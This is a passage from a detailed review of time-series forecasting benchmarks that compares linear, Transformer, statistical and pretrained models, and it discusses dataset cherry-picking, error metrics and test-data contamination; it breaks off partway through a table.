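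Brigato and colleagues see substantial differences between models on only two datasets, MotorImagery and BenzeneConcentration. That is fair for the four networks, which are within 10% of each other on ten of the 14 datasets, but less so for DLinear. On ETTh2, for example, DLinear's MSE is 28% to 30% higher than the networks'. DLinear comes last on five datasets and first on three, where it wins by less than 4%.

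The evidence that no network clearly beats the other networks is therefore stronger than the evidence that no network beats a linear model. The evidence against DLinear also does not apply to NLinear and RLinear, which did much better on ETTh2.

Some of the datasets don't test the strengths of certain networks. KDDCup2018 and PedestrianCounts have only one channel, so iTransformer has a single token and no other channel to attend to. It came last on KDDCup2018 and third on PedestrianCounts. Its average rank across these datasets and the 64-channel MotorImagery, where it won by a wide margin, is little help in deciding when to use it.

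Benavoli and colleagues propose a Bayesian analysis that would suit such data better. It estimates the probability that one model is better than another by more than a chosen margin, such as 1%, and the probability that the difference is too small to matter. A 90% probability that the difference is too small to matter would be evidence that the models perform about equally well, while an even split between the possibilities would mean that the data are inconclusive. A p-value of 0.95 does not distinguish between these two cases.

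### The reply to critics

*Position* anticipates the objections that the scores are not the best the models can achieve, that five recent models don't represent the field, and that some models consistently win on particular datasets.

Brigato and colleagues accept that these concerns are valid but say they aimed to show that recent models often improve little on earlier ones under consistent experimental conditions, not to produce a definitive ranking. They argue that if their scores are not optimal, that supports their point that small changes in the set-up can change the ranking. They chose recent models to examine the current state of the field, and they consider wins on particular datasets too narrow to make a model the best overall.

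The reply about imperfect scores is only partly convincing. Unstable rankings weaken claims of a general lead that rest on one set-up. But if a network scored badly because the search missed its best settings, we learn little from the result about how much it can improve on older models. In the preprint, Brigato and colleagues repeated the search for four models on ten datasets at horizon 96 and found nearly the same accuracy in most cases. This shows that the search is stable, but both searches could have missed the best settings.

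The journal version adds three models to represent the most active architecture families, which addresses the objection about the choice of models more directly. With eight models, Brigato and colleagues still conclude that the evidence does not support naming any one of them the best.

The reply about wins on particular datasets is right when a paper claims to have the best model overall, but forecasters rarely need one model for brain activity, rainfall and exchange rates. For signals like those in MotorImagery, the choice between iTransformer and DLinear matters a lot, since DLinear's MSE on that dataset is 2.7 times iTransformer's.

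Another objection, raised in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026), is that average MSE and mean absolute error capture only a narrow part of what makes a forecast good, and that improving them has become a goal in itself. Retuning every model makes the comparison fairer but doesn't address this objection, because Brigato and colleagues rank the models by the same two measures.

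## How the choice of datasets changes the winner

In *Position*, leaving out a single dataset, MotorImagery, removed nearly all of iTransformer's lead. Researchers who publish a new model choose their own datasets and may pick, deliberately or not, the ones on which it does well. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque and colleagues (2024) counted how many methods a researcher could make look best through the choice of datasets.

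"Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting" compares 13 classical and deep methods on 13 datasets (though its own list has 14), including M4's monthly, quarterly and yearly series. It ranks the methods by sMAPE on every subset of the datasets. With four datasets, the number most studies report, six of the 13 methods (46%) can come first and ten (77%) can finish in the top three, depending on which four are chosen.

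The choice of datasets is less likely to change the winner when more of them are used. Roque and colleagues report that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. That figure appears to come from the number of methods that can finish first, which falls from seven (54%) to four (31%).

"Risk" is a slightly misleading word here. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, and a method counts as a possible winner if it comes first in just one of them. The 46% is therefore the share of methods that a researcher could make look best by picking the right datasets, not the chance that someone who chose datasets without looking at the results would name the wrong method.

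A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose three methods have these sMAPE scores on five datasets:

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean, all five | Mean, 1–3 | Mean, 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 10 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Linear | 8 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 18 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| Network | 15 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 19 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 10.7 |

Smoothing is best over all five datasets, but the linear model wins if only datasets 1 to 3 are used, and the network wins if only datasets 2 to 4 are used. Smoothing wins on six of the ten possible sets of three datasets and the other two methods win on two each, so a set of three chosen at random would give the wrong winner 40% of the time. Smoothing wins on every set of four.

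Smoothing comes first on only one of the five datasets, but it never comes last. The real comparison had a similar result. Across all datasets, ETS (automatically chosen exponential smoothing) tied with N-HiTS, the successor to N-BEATS, for the best median rank, ahead of every other deep and classical method. ETS had the steadier results of the two.

Roque and colleagues also found that the ranks of recent deep methods depend more on the choice of datasets than the ranks of classical methods do. Choosing favourable datasets helps a method more when its results are uneven, so selective reporting is likely to favour deep methods over classical ones.

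Rankings also change between commonly used datasets. In *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained many models with one shared procedure, BasicTS+. On ETTh1, PatchTST's mean absolute error (MAE) was 13% lower than that of N-BEATS. On M4's monthly series, N-BEATS did better, with an OWA of 0.844 against PatchTST's 0.93. PatchTST was also slightly worse there than Comb, which scored 0.920. Autoformer's MAE was 40% lower than Informer's on ETTh1 but 24% higher on PEMS04, a road traffic dataset.

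### The complaint that the usual datasets flatter linear models

Some researchers think the standard long-horizon datasets make linear models look better than they are. In *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, Abdelmalak (2025) argues that the channels of ETT, Electricity, Weather and Traffic depend very little on each other, so complex models have few relationships to exploit and simple linear models can perform about as well.

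Haque, Goudar and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSynth*, make a broader version of this complaint and test it on artificial signals. Their first kind of signal is a wave whose height and average level drift over time:

$$s(t) = (1+\epsilon t)\,\sin(2\pi f t + \varphi) + a t$$

Here *f* is the frequency, φ the starting point in the cycle, ε the growth in height and *a* the slope of the trend. The second kind is a wave that alternately speeds up and slows down:

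$$s(t) = A \sin\!\left(2\pi f t + \beta \sin(2\pi f_{\text{mod}}\, t)\right) + c$$

The size and pace of these changes depend on β and *f*<sub>mod</sub>. The third kind adds two such waves together, each with its own parameters.

Haque and colleagues fitted the first formula to human pulse recordings and the other two to electrocardiograms to keep the signals realistic. They then drew new parameters at random from the resulting ranges. For each kind of signal, they generated 70 examples for training, 10 for validation and 20 for testing. Each example lasts 300 seconds and has ten values per second. The models received 50 past values and forecast the next 100.

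They tested twelve models from four families. The scores below are averages over the three kinds of signal:

| Family | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear | DLinear 0.079, Linear 0.081, FITS 0.089 |
| Multilayer perceptron | N-BEATS 0.028, FreTS 0.035, plain two-layer network 0.051 |
| Convolutional | MICN-Mean 0.011, MICN-Regre 0.030, ModernTCN 0.060 |
| Transformer | PatchTST 0.027, plain Transformer 0.042, Autoformer 0.089 |

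DLinear's error is about seven times that of MICN-Mean, the best network, and three times that of PatchTST. But one nonlinear model, Autoformer, does no better than the worst linear model. In Haque and colleagues' statistical test, six of the nine networks had a significantly lower MAE than Linear, and the exceptions were Autoformer, ModernTCN and the two-layer network.

Haque and colleagues conclude that the networks' advantage grows as signals become more complex. Their results on frequency error, the gap between the main frequencies of the forecast and the true signal, fit this conclusion because linear models do worst when two waves are combined. The MAE results don't fit it, because by that measure linear models do worst on the drifting signals, which contain only one wave.

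### Why the linear models fail on these signals

According to Haque and colleagues, linear models predict a simple oscillation, or even the overall average, whatever the signal looks like. They attribute the models' poor results on drifting signals to a failure to capture the drift, but the algebra suggests a different cause.

With ten values per second, a pure wave of frequency *f* follows the rule

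$$s_{t+1} = 2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f}{10}\right) s_t - s_{t-1}.$$

This linear forecast is exact. If the frequency is known, a fixed weighted sum of the last six values also forecasts the drifting signal exactly, whatever its slope and growth.

The right weights depend on the frequency. In the training signals with drift, *f* runs from 0.85 to 1.10 cycles per second, and the weight on the last value in the rule above falls from 1.72 to 1.54 over that range. A network can estimate the frequency from the window and adjust its forecast, while a linear model must use the same weights for every signal. Over the ten-second horizon, the slowest wave completes 8.5 cycles and the fastest 11, so a forecast that compromises between them will tend to flatten towards the average.

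A linear model with 50 weights can handle several frequencies at once, but it may need large and finely balanced weights to do so. Haque and colleagues trained the linear models with a penalty on large weights (weight decay) of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 to 0.001 for the networks. The stronger penalty may have widened the gap, and a least squares fit would have been a useful check.

The comparison puts the linear models at a disadvantage in two other ways. All three Transformers normalised their windows, but the study includes neither NLinear nor RLinear, the linear models that adjust for level. Haque and colleagues also used only one window length, half the horizon, although linear models have often gained from longer windows on real data.

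### How far synthetic signals bear on real data

The results are most relevant to signals like those Haque and colleagues imitated. Heart rates differ between people and change over time, so a forecaster for new patients must handle varying frequencies. Testing on separate signals is also stricter than the usual test on a later part of the same recording.

Electricity use and road traffic, by contrast, have daily and weekly cycles of fixed length, so a linear model can use the same weights for every window. Li and colleagues showed that a linear map can forecast a repeating series perfectly under this condition. TimeSynth therefore gives little reason to expect linear models to fail on Electricity or Traffic.

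The artificial signals also contain little noise. Haque and colleagues trained every model on clean signals and added noise only in some of the tests, where it was at most a tenth of the signal's typical size. Their results therefore can't show whether Transformers lose to linear models because they overfit to noise in the training data, as Zeng and colleagues had suggested.

Haque and colleagues tested the models on signals with frequencies outside the training range. On drifting signals, the MAE of the linear models rose sharply, while PatchTST and MICN tracked the wave much better. The linear models' frequency error hardly changed, but only because they produced much the same oscillation as before. The networks' forecasts shifted with the new frequencies but were sometimes badly wrong. A practitioner might prefer a forecast that is always mediocre to one that is usually good but occasionally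 far off, so the networks' lower average error doesn't necessarily make them the better choice.

### Trend, drift and stable cycles

Two benchmark studies offer similar rules for choosing between Transformers and linear models on a given dataset. Shao and colleagues propose that Transformers do better on data with clear and stable patterns, and linear models on data that drift or have no clear pattern. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *TFB*, found that linear models do well on data with a rising trend or a large shift, and Transformers on data with marked seasonality.

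Shao and colleagues tested their rule at a horizon of 336 steps. They used two traffic datasets with stable daily cycles, PEMS04 and PEMS08, and two that drift, ETTh2 and ETTm2. The table gives the MAE in the original units:

| Dataset | Pattern | FEDformer | Best linear model | Linear model's error relative to FEDformer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS04 | Stable | 26.89 | 37.42 | 39% higher |
| PEMS08 | Stable | 25.14 | 34.04 | 35% higher |
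| ETTh2 | Drifting | 3.27 | 3.13 | 4% lower |
| ETTm2 | Drifting | 2.70 | 2.49 | 8% lower |

The training records help explain the pattern. On PEMS08, DLinear's error did not fall with more training, even on the training data, so the model was too simple for the task. On ETTh2, FEDformer's training error kept falling, but its errors on the validation and test data were already rising after two passes through the data, a clear sign of overfitting.

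Shao and colleagues conclude that Zeng and colleagues' verdict on Transformers was biased because it rested on datasets that lacked stable patterns. They add that testing only on such datasets can create an illusion of progress.

However, the evidence for the part of the rule about drift is weak. The three Transformers in this test, Informer, Autoformer and FEDformer, are older models. PatchTST, which Shao and colleagues include in a later table, nearly ties with the best linear model on ETTh1 (1.60 against 1.58) and ETTm1 (1.37 against 1.38). They also sorted the datasets by looking at plots, because they had no accepted measure of predictability.

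The half about stable patterns holds up better, but its size is uncertain. Qiu and colleagues also tested PEMS04 at 336 steps, and their results look very different:

| Model | MAE relative to best linear model, Shao and colleagues | MAE relative to best linear model, Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 31% lower | 7% lower |
| Informer | 25% lower | about the same |
| FEDformer | 28% lower | 184% higher |

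Shao and colleagues measured errors in the original units, which gives busy roads more weight, while Qiu and colleagues used standardised data. The two studies also trained the models differently. Neither difference seems large enough to explain why FEDformer's error is almost three times that of a linear model in one study and well below it in the other. A failed training run is a more likely explanation. PatchTST beats the linear models in both studies, which is better evidence for the rule.

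Qiu and colleagues measured the features of each dataset instead of judging them by eye. They split a series into a trend *T*, a seasonal part *S* and a remainder *R*, and calculated

$$\text{trend strength} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(T+R)}\right).$$

A value near 1 means that the trend is large compared with the irregular movements. Seasonal strength uses *S* in place of *T*.

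Part of their case rests on the one dataset, out of 25, that scored highest on each feature. The table shows the MAE on three of these, at a horizon of 24 steps for the first two and 96 for Electricity:

| Dataset | Strongest feature | NLinear | DLinear | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRED-MD (US economic indicators) | Trend | 0.931 | 1.070 | 1.014 |
| NYSE (share prices) | Shift | 0.283 | 0.335 | 0.296 |
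| Electricity | Seasonality | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.233 |

NLinear beats PatchTST on the first two datasets, but DLinear loses to PatchTST on both. NLinear and DLinear are both linear, so NLinear's advantage over DLinear probably comes from its adjustment for level. On Electricity, PatchTST's lead is only about 1%.

Qiu and colleagues' results on 8,068 single series go against the claim about trends. The figures below are average MASE scores, with the better of NLinear and DLinear in each row:

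| Series | Best linear model | PatchTST | Linear model's excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trend | 2.914 | 2.220 | 31% |
| No clear trend | 1.131 | 1.007 | 12% |
| Large shift | 2.747 | 2.138 | 28% |
| No large shift | 1.410 | 1.142 | 23% |
| Clear seasonality | 2.409 | 1.660 | 45% |
| No clear seasonality | 1.733 | 1.639 | 6% |

The linear models are further behind PatchTST on series with a trend or a shift than on series without one, the reverse of what the rule predicts. The seasonal figures support the rule. However, the models had very little data, because Qiu and colleagues trained a separate model for each series and set the look-back window to 1.25 times the horizon, which is only seven or eight values for yearly data.

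The study also tested an ordinary linear regression, which had the lowest percentage error on 737 of the 4,259 series with a clear trend, more than any other method. It also won most often on seasonal series, where Transformers should have had the advantage. Yet its average MASE on trending series was 7.9 billion, the worst of any method, because it failed completely on some of them.

*QuitoBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, finds that forecastability, a measure of how regular and free of noise a series is, affects forecasting difficulty more than trend or seasonality does. The hardest group has a strong trend, weak seasonality and low forecastability, with an average MAE of 0.749 compared with 0.205 in the easiest group. On these hardest series, the Transformer Crossformer did best and the statistical baselines failed badly, although the rule would favour simple models.

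A whole dataset may also be too coarse a unit for such rules, since one channel can have a trend while another has none. *It's TIME* (2026) therefore groups individual channels by their features. Its 50 datasets are new, so pretrained models can't have seen the test data in training. Readers can compare the 12 pretrained models it covers on channels with the same features, even if those channels come from different datasets.

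A forecaster can reasonably expect a good network to beat a linear model on stable, strongly cyclical data such as PEMS08. The case for choosing a linear model just because a series has a trend is much weaker, and adjusting for the series' level seems to matter more than whether the model is linear.

### Whether average error is too narrow a test

All of these rankings depend on the average distance between forecast and true values over the whole test. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask what has really improved when a new model lowers the MSE by 0.003. They propose judging forecasts on closeness to the true values, preservation of structure such as trend and seasonality, and usefulness for the decision at hand.

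A forecast with a higher average error can be more useful than one with a lower error. Suppose demand over five days is 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. One forecast predicts the peak a day late, as 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, and has an MSE of 40. Another predicts 2 every day and has an MSE of 16. A manager who needs to know that a peak is coming would probably prefer the first forecast.

Haque and colleagues' results show that MAE can hide differences between real models. PatchTST and N-BEATS have almost the same MAE on the artificial signals (0.027 and 0.028), but N-BEATS's average phase error, which measures how far the forecast wave is out of step with the actual one, is more than three times as high. The median phase errors are close, so N-BEATS was mostly in step but sometimes far out of it.

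Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also want researchers to look at individual test windows. They plot DLinear's best, worst and most typical forecasts of oil temperature in ETTm2, and the forecasts differ greatly in quality. A high error in one window may reflect a sudden disturbance that no model could have foreseen. Researchers could easily report the spread of errors, since they already calculate an error for every window.

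Their argument about noise is less convincing. They suggest that a model that smooths over isolated outliers may be more useful but score worse than one that follows noisy observations closely. That can happen when fitting a model to past data, but a forecaster cannot follow noise that has not yet occurred. If the outliers are truly unpredictable, a smooth forecast should already score better on MSE.

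Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also do not rank any models by structure or usefulness, so they do not show whether networks or simple baselines would gain from their proposal. Adding measures would give researchers more ways to make a favourite method come first, because they could select the measure as well as the four datasets. Fixing both before running the comparison would prevent this.

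## Pretrained forecasting models against statistical and linear baselines

Most of the networks compared so far learned from the same dataset they were tested on. A pretrained forecasting model learns from many other datasets and then forecasts a new series without further training (zero-shot forecasting). These models are now the strongest case for deep learning. The best of them have errors about a third lower than those of seasonal naive, which repeats the last value from the same season. Their lead over good statistical methods and well-tuned linear models is smaller and less certain.

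### How a pretrained model learns and forecasts

Developers start by collecting many time series. The first version of TimesFM used about 100 billion time points, according to *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026). TimesFM-3 used more than a trillion. Ebrahim and colleagues list its sources as a public pretraining collection, Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, and artificial series.

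*$t_0$* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes t0-alpha, a model with 102 million parameters. In the last phase of its training, only 8% of the series were unaltered real data. Another 26% were mixtures of real series, and the remaining 66% came from programs that generate artificial trends, cycles, level shifts and links between series.

Training turns each series into many forecasting exercises. For example, a series of 320 values gives ten patches of 32. The network predicts the second patch from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, which makes nine exercises. Chronos-2, Amazon's pretrained model, splits each training example only once, into a past and a future, and learns to predict the future from the past.

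The first TimesFM minimised the squared error of these predictions. Most current models instead predict several quantiles for each future step. The 90% quantile, for instance, is a value that the outcome should stay below nine times out of ten. For a quantile level *q*, an actual value *y* and a forecast *ŷ*, the training loss is

$$\rho_q(y-\hat y) = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y \\ (1-q)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{if } y < \hat y. \end{cases}$$

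Suppose *q* is 0.9 and the actual value is 100. A forecast of 90 has a loss of 9, while a forecast of 110 has a loss of only 1. The network therefore learns to set this quantile high enough that the outcome rarely exceeds it. At *q* = 0.5, equal misses in either direction have the same loss, so the network learns the median. TimesFM-3 uses its median as its point forecast, which suits absolute error measures such as MASE.

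t0-alpha and TimesFM-3 are also trained on runs of blank patches. This prepares them for forecasting, where the future is a run of blanks after the known values. To forecast 96 steps, t0-alpha adds three blank patches to the history and predicts the quantiles for all of them in one pass. Beyond 1,024 steps, it forecasts in chunks and adds each chunk to the history before producing the next.

Attention weights change with the input, so the same network can continue a daily cycle in one series and a weekly cycle in another. A linear baseline needs new weights to do this well, and a statistical method has to estimate its parameters from the new series alone. A short history also gives a pretrained model little information. For example, 24 monthly values fill only part of a single TimesFM-3 patch.

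### The lead over seasonal naive on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

GIFT-Eval, the most widely used benchmark for pretrained models, has 97 tasks built from 23 datasets. For each task, it divides a model's MASE by that of seasonal naive. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios:

$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{97} \frac{\text{MASE}_i^{\text{model}}}{\text{MASE}_i^{\text{seasonal naive}}}\right)^{1/97}$$

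With a geometric mean, halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. GIFT-Eval calculates a second score in the same way from the CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), which measures the error of all the predicted quantiles together. Meyer and colleagues gave the following scores on 22 September 2026:

| Model | Parameters | MASE score | CRPS score |
|---|---|---|---|
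| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.667 | 0.456 |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 385 million | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.687 | 0.474 |
| Toto-2.0 (largest version) | 2.45 billion | 0.696 | 0.476 |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.698 | 0.485 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 231 million | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Seasonal naive | – | 1.000 | 1.000 |

TimesFM-3's MASE is 33% lower than seasonal naive's, and Chronos-2's is 30% lower. The lead is larger on CRPS, at 54% for TimesFM-3, but some of the extra lead may be due to the naive method's crude uncertainty estimates.

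The other main benchmark, fev-bench, has 100 tasks, 68 of which include covariates or several series to forecast together. Its skill score is the percentage by which a model's quantile loss is lower than that of seasonal naive, again using a geometric mean. In September 2026, t0-beta scored 46.7, 2.0 points behind the leading model.

Some pretrained models owe part of their lead over seasonal naive on fev-bench to covariates, which seasonal naive does not use. On the 30 tasks where covariates such as holidays or planned promotions are known in advance, using them raised t0-alpha's skill score by 6.3 points. A regression with the same covariates would be a fairer baseline on these tasks. However, TiRex also ranks near the top, and it forecasts each series only from its own past.

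Seasonal naive is not always the best simple rule. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares models with four simple rules on eight categories of GIFT-Eval's short-horizon data. In one category, the drift rule, which extends the average past change, had an error 20% lower than seasonal naive's. TimesFM-3's lead in that category is 40% over seasonal naive and 26% over drift. It still beats the best of the four rules in every category, by 26% to 49%.

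### Which statistical and linear methods are on the leaderboards

The GIFT-Eval leaderboard includes versions of ARIMA, ETS and Theta with settings selected automatically for each series. The files in *ADD tempo ensemble*, a change proposed by the Hugging Face user idevede, show that the leaderboard also includes DLinear. Ebrahim and colleagues note that the fev-bench baselines also include automatic ARIMA and ETS.

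Meyer and colleagues leave statistical methods out of their ranking and give no scores for them, stating only that pretrained models systematically outperform statistical methods. The 33% lead over seasonal naive therefore overstates the lead over a good statistical method by an unknown amount. On M4, ProLogistica Soft's weighted average of statistical forecasts had an OWA 16% below that of Naive2, so classical methods can achieve a sizeable part of a lead over a naive rule.

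Beating DLinear on the leaderboard is weak evidence that a model would beat well-tuned linear regression, because DLinear, unlike NLinear, does not adjust for changes in a series' level.

GIFT-Eval also barely tests the quarterly and yearly series that make up 47% of M4, with only one of its 97 tasks for each. Much of GIFT-Eval consists of hourly or more frequent data with long histories, where a network has more to learn from and automatic ARIMA is weakest.

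### TimesFM-3 against ARIMA, ETS and Theta

Ebrahim and colleagues compared TimesFM-3 directly with classical methods in October 2026. So that the model could not have seen the test data, they generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes. Six of these suit ARIMA or ETS by design. The other three produce a sudden change of level, growth that slows towards a ceiling, and intermittent demand, where most values are zero. The histories had 24, 48, 96 or 200 values, and the horizon was 12 steps.

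No method was the most accurate in every setting. Automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 when a seasonal ARIMA process generated the data and the history covered at least four cycles. On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 had no advantage over simple benchmarks calculated from the history.

TimesFM-3's strength was avoiding large failures. For each of the 36 combinations of process and history length, Ebrahim and colleagues divided each method's average error by that of the best method. TimesFM-3's ratio never exceeded 1.31, while every classical method had a ratio of 2.2 or more in at least one combination.

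The largest classical failures came from histories with only two seasonal cycles. In these cases, automatic ARIMA and ETS defaulted to non-seasonal models, even though Ebrahim and colleagues had supplied the seasonal length. Without these cases, automatic ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.62. An analyst who knows that sales peak every December could specify a seasonal method, so some of the failures come from the automatic selection rather than the classical models themselves.

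The result is also limited because Ebrahim and colleagues chose the worst-case ratio after seeing the data, although they had fixed the processes and methods in advance. The advantage also disappeared at longer horizons. At steps 25 to 48, TimesFM-3 and two other pretrained models predicted a decline in the series that should have levelled off, and automatic ARIMA had the smaller worst case on the other processes.

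On real data, the results were more even. Ebrahim and colleagues scored TimesFM-3 on the official test period of 1,000 monthly M4 series. It was about as accurate as the entries ranked fifth to seventh in 2018 and less accurate than the top four. The sixth-placed entry was the median of four standard statistical methods, so on these series one of the best pretrained models of 2026 was about as accurate as a simple combination of methods already available in 2018.

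This does not contradict the GIFT-Eval results, because monthly M4 series are short and the two benchmarks test different things. A retailer with three years of monthly sales may gain little from TimesFM-3, while a power company with years of hourly readings may gain more. The retailer would also need to check the licence, which allows only non-commercial use of the model's weights.

### A linear autoregression that looks back 512 steps

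The main challenge to pretrained models on high-frequency data comes from a very old linear method. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, compared pretrained models with an autoregression, which predicts the next value as a constant *c* plus a weighted sum of the last *L* values:

$$\hat y_{T+1} = c + \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_j\, y_{T+1-j}$$

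The model is a plain autoregression, which is ARIMA without the part that uses past forecast errors, and it makes iterated forecasts. Researchers had already tried automatic ARIMA on the long-horizon datasets and found that it performed poorly, which may explain why few of them tested a plain autoregression.

Xu and colleagues point out that automatic ARIMA usually considers only about the last five values. On ETTm1, which has a reading every 15 minutes, five values cover 75 minutes, so the method cannot use values from the same time the day before. Seasonal terms can include older values, and the version Ebrahim and colleagues used allows up to two. This works for monthly data with a season of 12 steps but becomes slow when a season has 96.

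Xu and colleagues' version, Auto-AR, makes three choices automatically:

1. A statistical test decides whether to forecast the values themselves or the changes between them. On all the long-horizon datasets, it chose the changes.
2. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit but penalises extra weights, selects the look-back window, usually from lengths up to 512 steps.
3. The procedure then fits one set of weights to all channels of the dataset.

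Leaving out the past forecast errors makes the calculation simple enough to run on a GPU, so the search can cover much longer windows. The resulting model has at most 513 weights.

Xu and colleagues compared Auto-AR with nine versions of pretrained models on seven long-horizon datasets, leaving out Exchange and ILI. With four horizons each, this made 28 tasks. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) and the average rank among 13 methods:

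| Method | Training on the target dataset | Average RMSE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM, larger version | Fine-tuning | 0.538 | 2.21 |
| S²IP-LLM | Fine-tuning | 0.545 | 3.54 |
| MOMENT | Fine-tuning | 0.550 | 5.14 |
| Auto-AR | Full training | 0.551 | 5.45 |
| GPT4TS | Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 6.70 |
| Autoregression, untuned | Full training | 0.556 | 6.57 |
| DLinear | Full training | 0.567 | 8.13 |
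| TimesFM, first version | None | 0.574 | 7.38 |
| Automatic ARIMA | Full training | 0.896 | 12.82 |

Auto-AR's RMSE is 39% lower than automatic ARIMA's. The long window explains most of this difference, since the untuned autoregression, which also has a long window but no differencing, comes within 1% of Auto-AR. On ETTm1 at horizon 96, Auto-AR has an MSE of 0.299 and automatic ARIMA has an MSE of 1.131, which is worse than a constant forecast's MSE of about 1.

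Xu and colleagues claim in their introduction that tuned autoregression matches or outperforms every open-source pretrained model. This is slightly too strong, because TTM, a small pretrained network, has a 2% lower RMSE and a clearly better average rank. They acknowledge TTM's lead in their results and call it marginal. It is still remarkable that the autoregression, with 513 weights, comes so close to networks with millions.

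Auto-AR also takes little computing time. Choosing its settings took 0.2 hours on a graphics processor and the final fit took 0.01 hours, compared with 0.71 hours to fine-tune TTM once. When Xu and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, TTM's lead over Auto-AR stayed at about 2%, so pretraining did not help more when data were scarce.

Auto-AR forecasts one step at a time but still beats DLinear, a direct forecaster. Zeng and colleagues hypothesized that one-step forecasting was why older baselines did badly, but on these datasets the short window seems to have hurt those baselines more than one-step forecasting did.

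### Auto-AR without training data

The first TimesFM had a harder task than Auto-AR in that comparison because it had not trained on the target dataset. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested a zero-shot version of Auto-AR, which learns only from the 512 past values that a pretrained model would receive. This version cuts those values into overlapping pieces and fits a shorter autoregression, with a window of 64 to 192 steps.

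The table shows the MSE of this version and four pretrained models, averaged over the four ETT datasets:

| Method | Horizon 96 | Horizon 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-AR, zero-shot | 0.318 | 0.622 |
| Moirai | 0.316 | 0.425 |
| TimesFM, first version | 0.327 | 0.486 |
| TEMPO | 0.331 | 0.457 |
| Toto | 0.227 | 0.383 |

At 96 steps, Auto-AR matched three of the four pretrained models using only 512 past values. At 720 steps, its error was well above all of theirs. Pretraining therefore seems to help most with long forecasts, where small errors in an autoregression's weights build up.

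Toto, a model from the monitoring company Datadog, did much better than Auto-AR at both horizons. However, its MSE of 0.093 on ETTh2 at horizon 96 is about a third of the next best score from any method, and a gap this large on one dataset could come from a difference in the data or the scaling. Without ETTh2, Toto's error at horizon 96 is still 15% below Auto-AR's.

### Whether newer models have overtaken Auto-AR

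Toto had already beaten the fully trained Auto-AR in 2024. Its average RMSE was 5% lower on the six datasets with scores for both, although Xu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to ETTh2.

Pretrained models have also improved since then. On the 2026 TIME benchmark, TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai 2.0 each have a MASE 15% lower than the first version of the same model. The first TimesFM was only 4% behind the fully trained Auto-AR in RMSE, so a similar improvement on the long-horizon datasets would put TimesFM-2.5 ahead.

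The newest models have therefore probably overtaken Auto-AR on average, but this inference combines results from different datasets and error measures. Running Auto-AR on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME would test it directly. Auto-AR is so fast that leaderboard organisers could easily add it.

### When the test data are in the training data

A pretrained model's training data may include the test series, a problem researchers call contamination. The model can then use memorized values in its forecast, so a good score is weak evidence of how well it will forecast a new series. The risk is especially high for M4 because anyone has been able to download its test values since 2018.

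Contamination is widespread. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a count by Meyer et al. (2025), a different group from the developers of t0, which found that only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models had never appeared in any model's training data. Even an overlap of 0.1% could change a model's mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

Test data can leak into pretraining even after exact copies are removed, because the same recording may appear under another name or at a different interval, such as daily instead of hourly. Related series can also leak information about each other's future. For example, training on one city's electricity use during a heat wave can help a model forecast a neighbouring city's use in the same week, even if the model has never seen that city's data.

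Developers disclose their training data in varying detail. Google gives end dates for the Wikipedia and search data used to train TimesFM-3, and Meyer and colleagues describe all five collections used to train t0-alpha. Datadog trained Toto partly on internal monitoring data, which outsiders cannot compare with a test set.

The leaderboards also include information about contamination. In the code that idevede proposed to change, GIFT-Eval has a column called "TestData Leakage", with the values "No", "Yes" and "N/A". The code lists models marked "No" first and ranks by MASE within each group. The small version of the original Chronos is marked "Yes" and DLinear is marked "No". The mark is stored in each model's configuration file, so it is only as reliable as the information developers provide.

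For fev-bench, each model has a leakage rate rather than a yes-or-no label. *TS-ICL* (2026), which introduces another pretrained model, uses these rates to exclude competitors whose training data overlaps substantially with the benchmark. Excluding them makes the comparison cleaner but can also remove strong competitors.

If TimesFM-3's training data included some of the M4 test values, its true position among the 2018 entries would be lower than fifth to seventh. Ebrahim and colleagues also tested it on 101 macroeconomic series, using only values observed after the end of its documented training data, and found no statistically significant difference between it and the classical methods. The test could easily have missed a small lead, because it used only 101 series and many of them probably move together.

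### Fresh data in the TIME benchmark

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built the TIME benchmark to avoid contamination. They collected 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, from sources such as government portals, industrial partners and ocean sensors. The datasets form 98 tasks, with forecast horizons that match real decisions, such as a few hours for parking spaces and a year for monthly economic data.

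If memory explained most of the success on GIFT-Eval, the same models should do clearly worse on TIME. Most of them did slightly better. The table gives the MASE relative to seasonal naive on both benchmarks:

| Model | GIFT-Eval | TIME |
|---|---|---|
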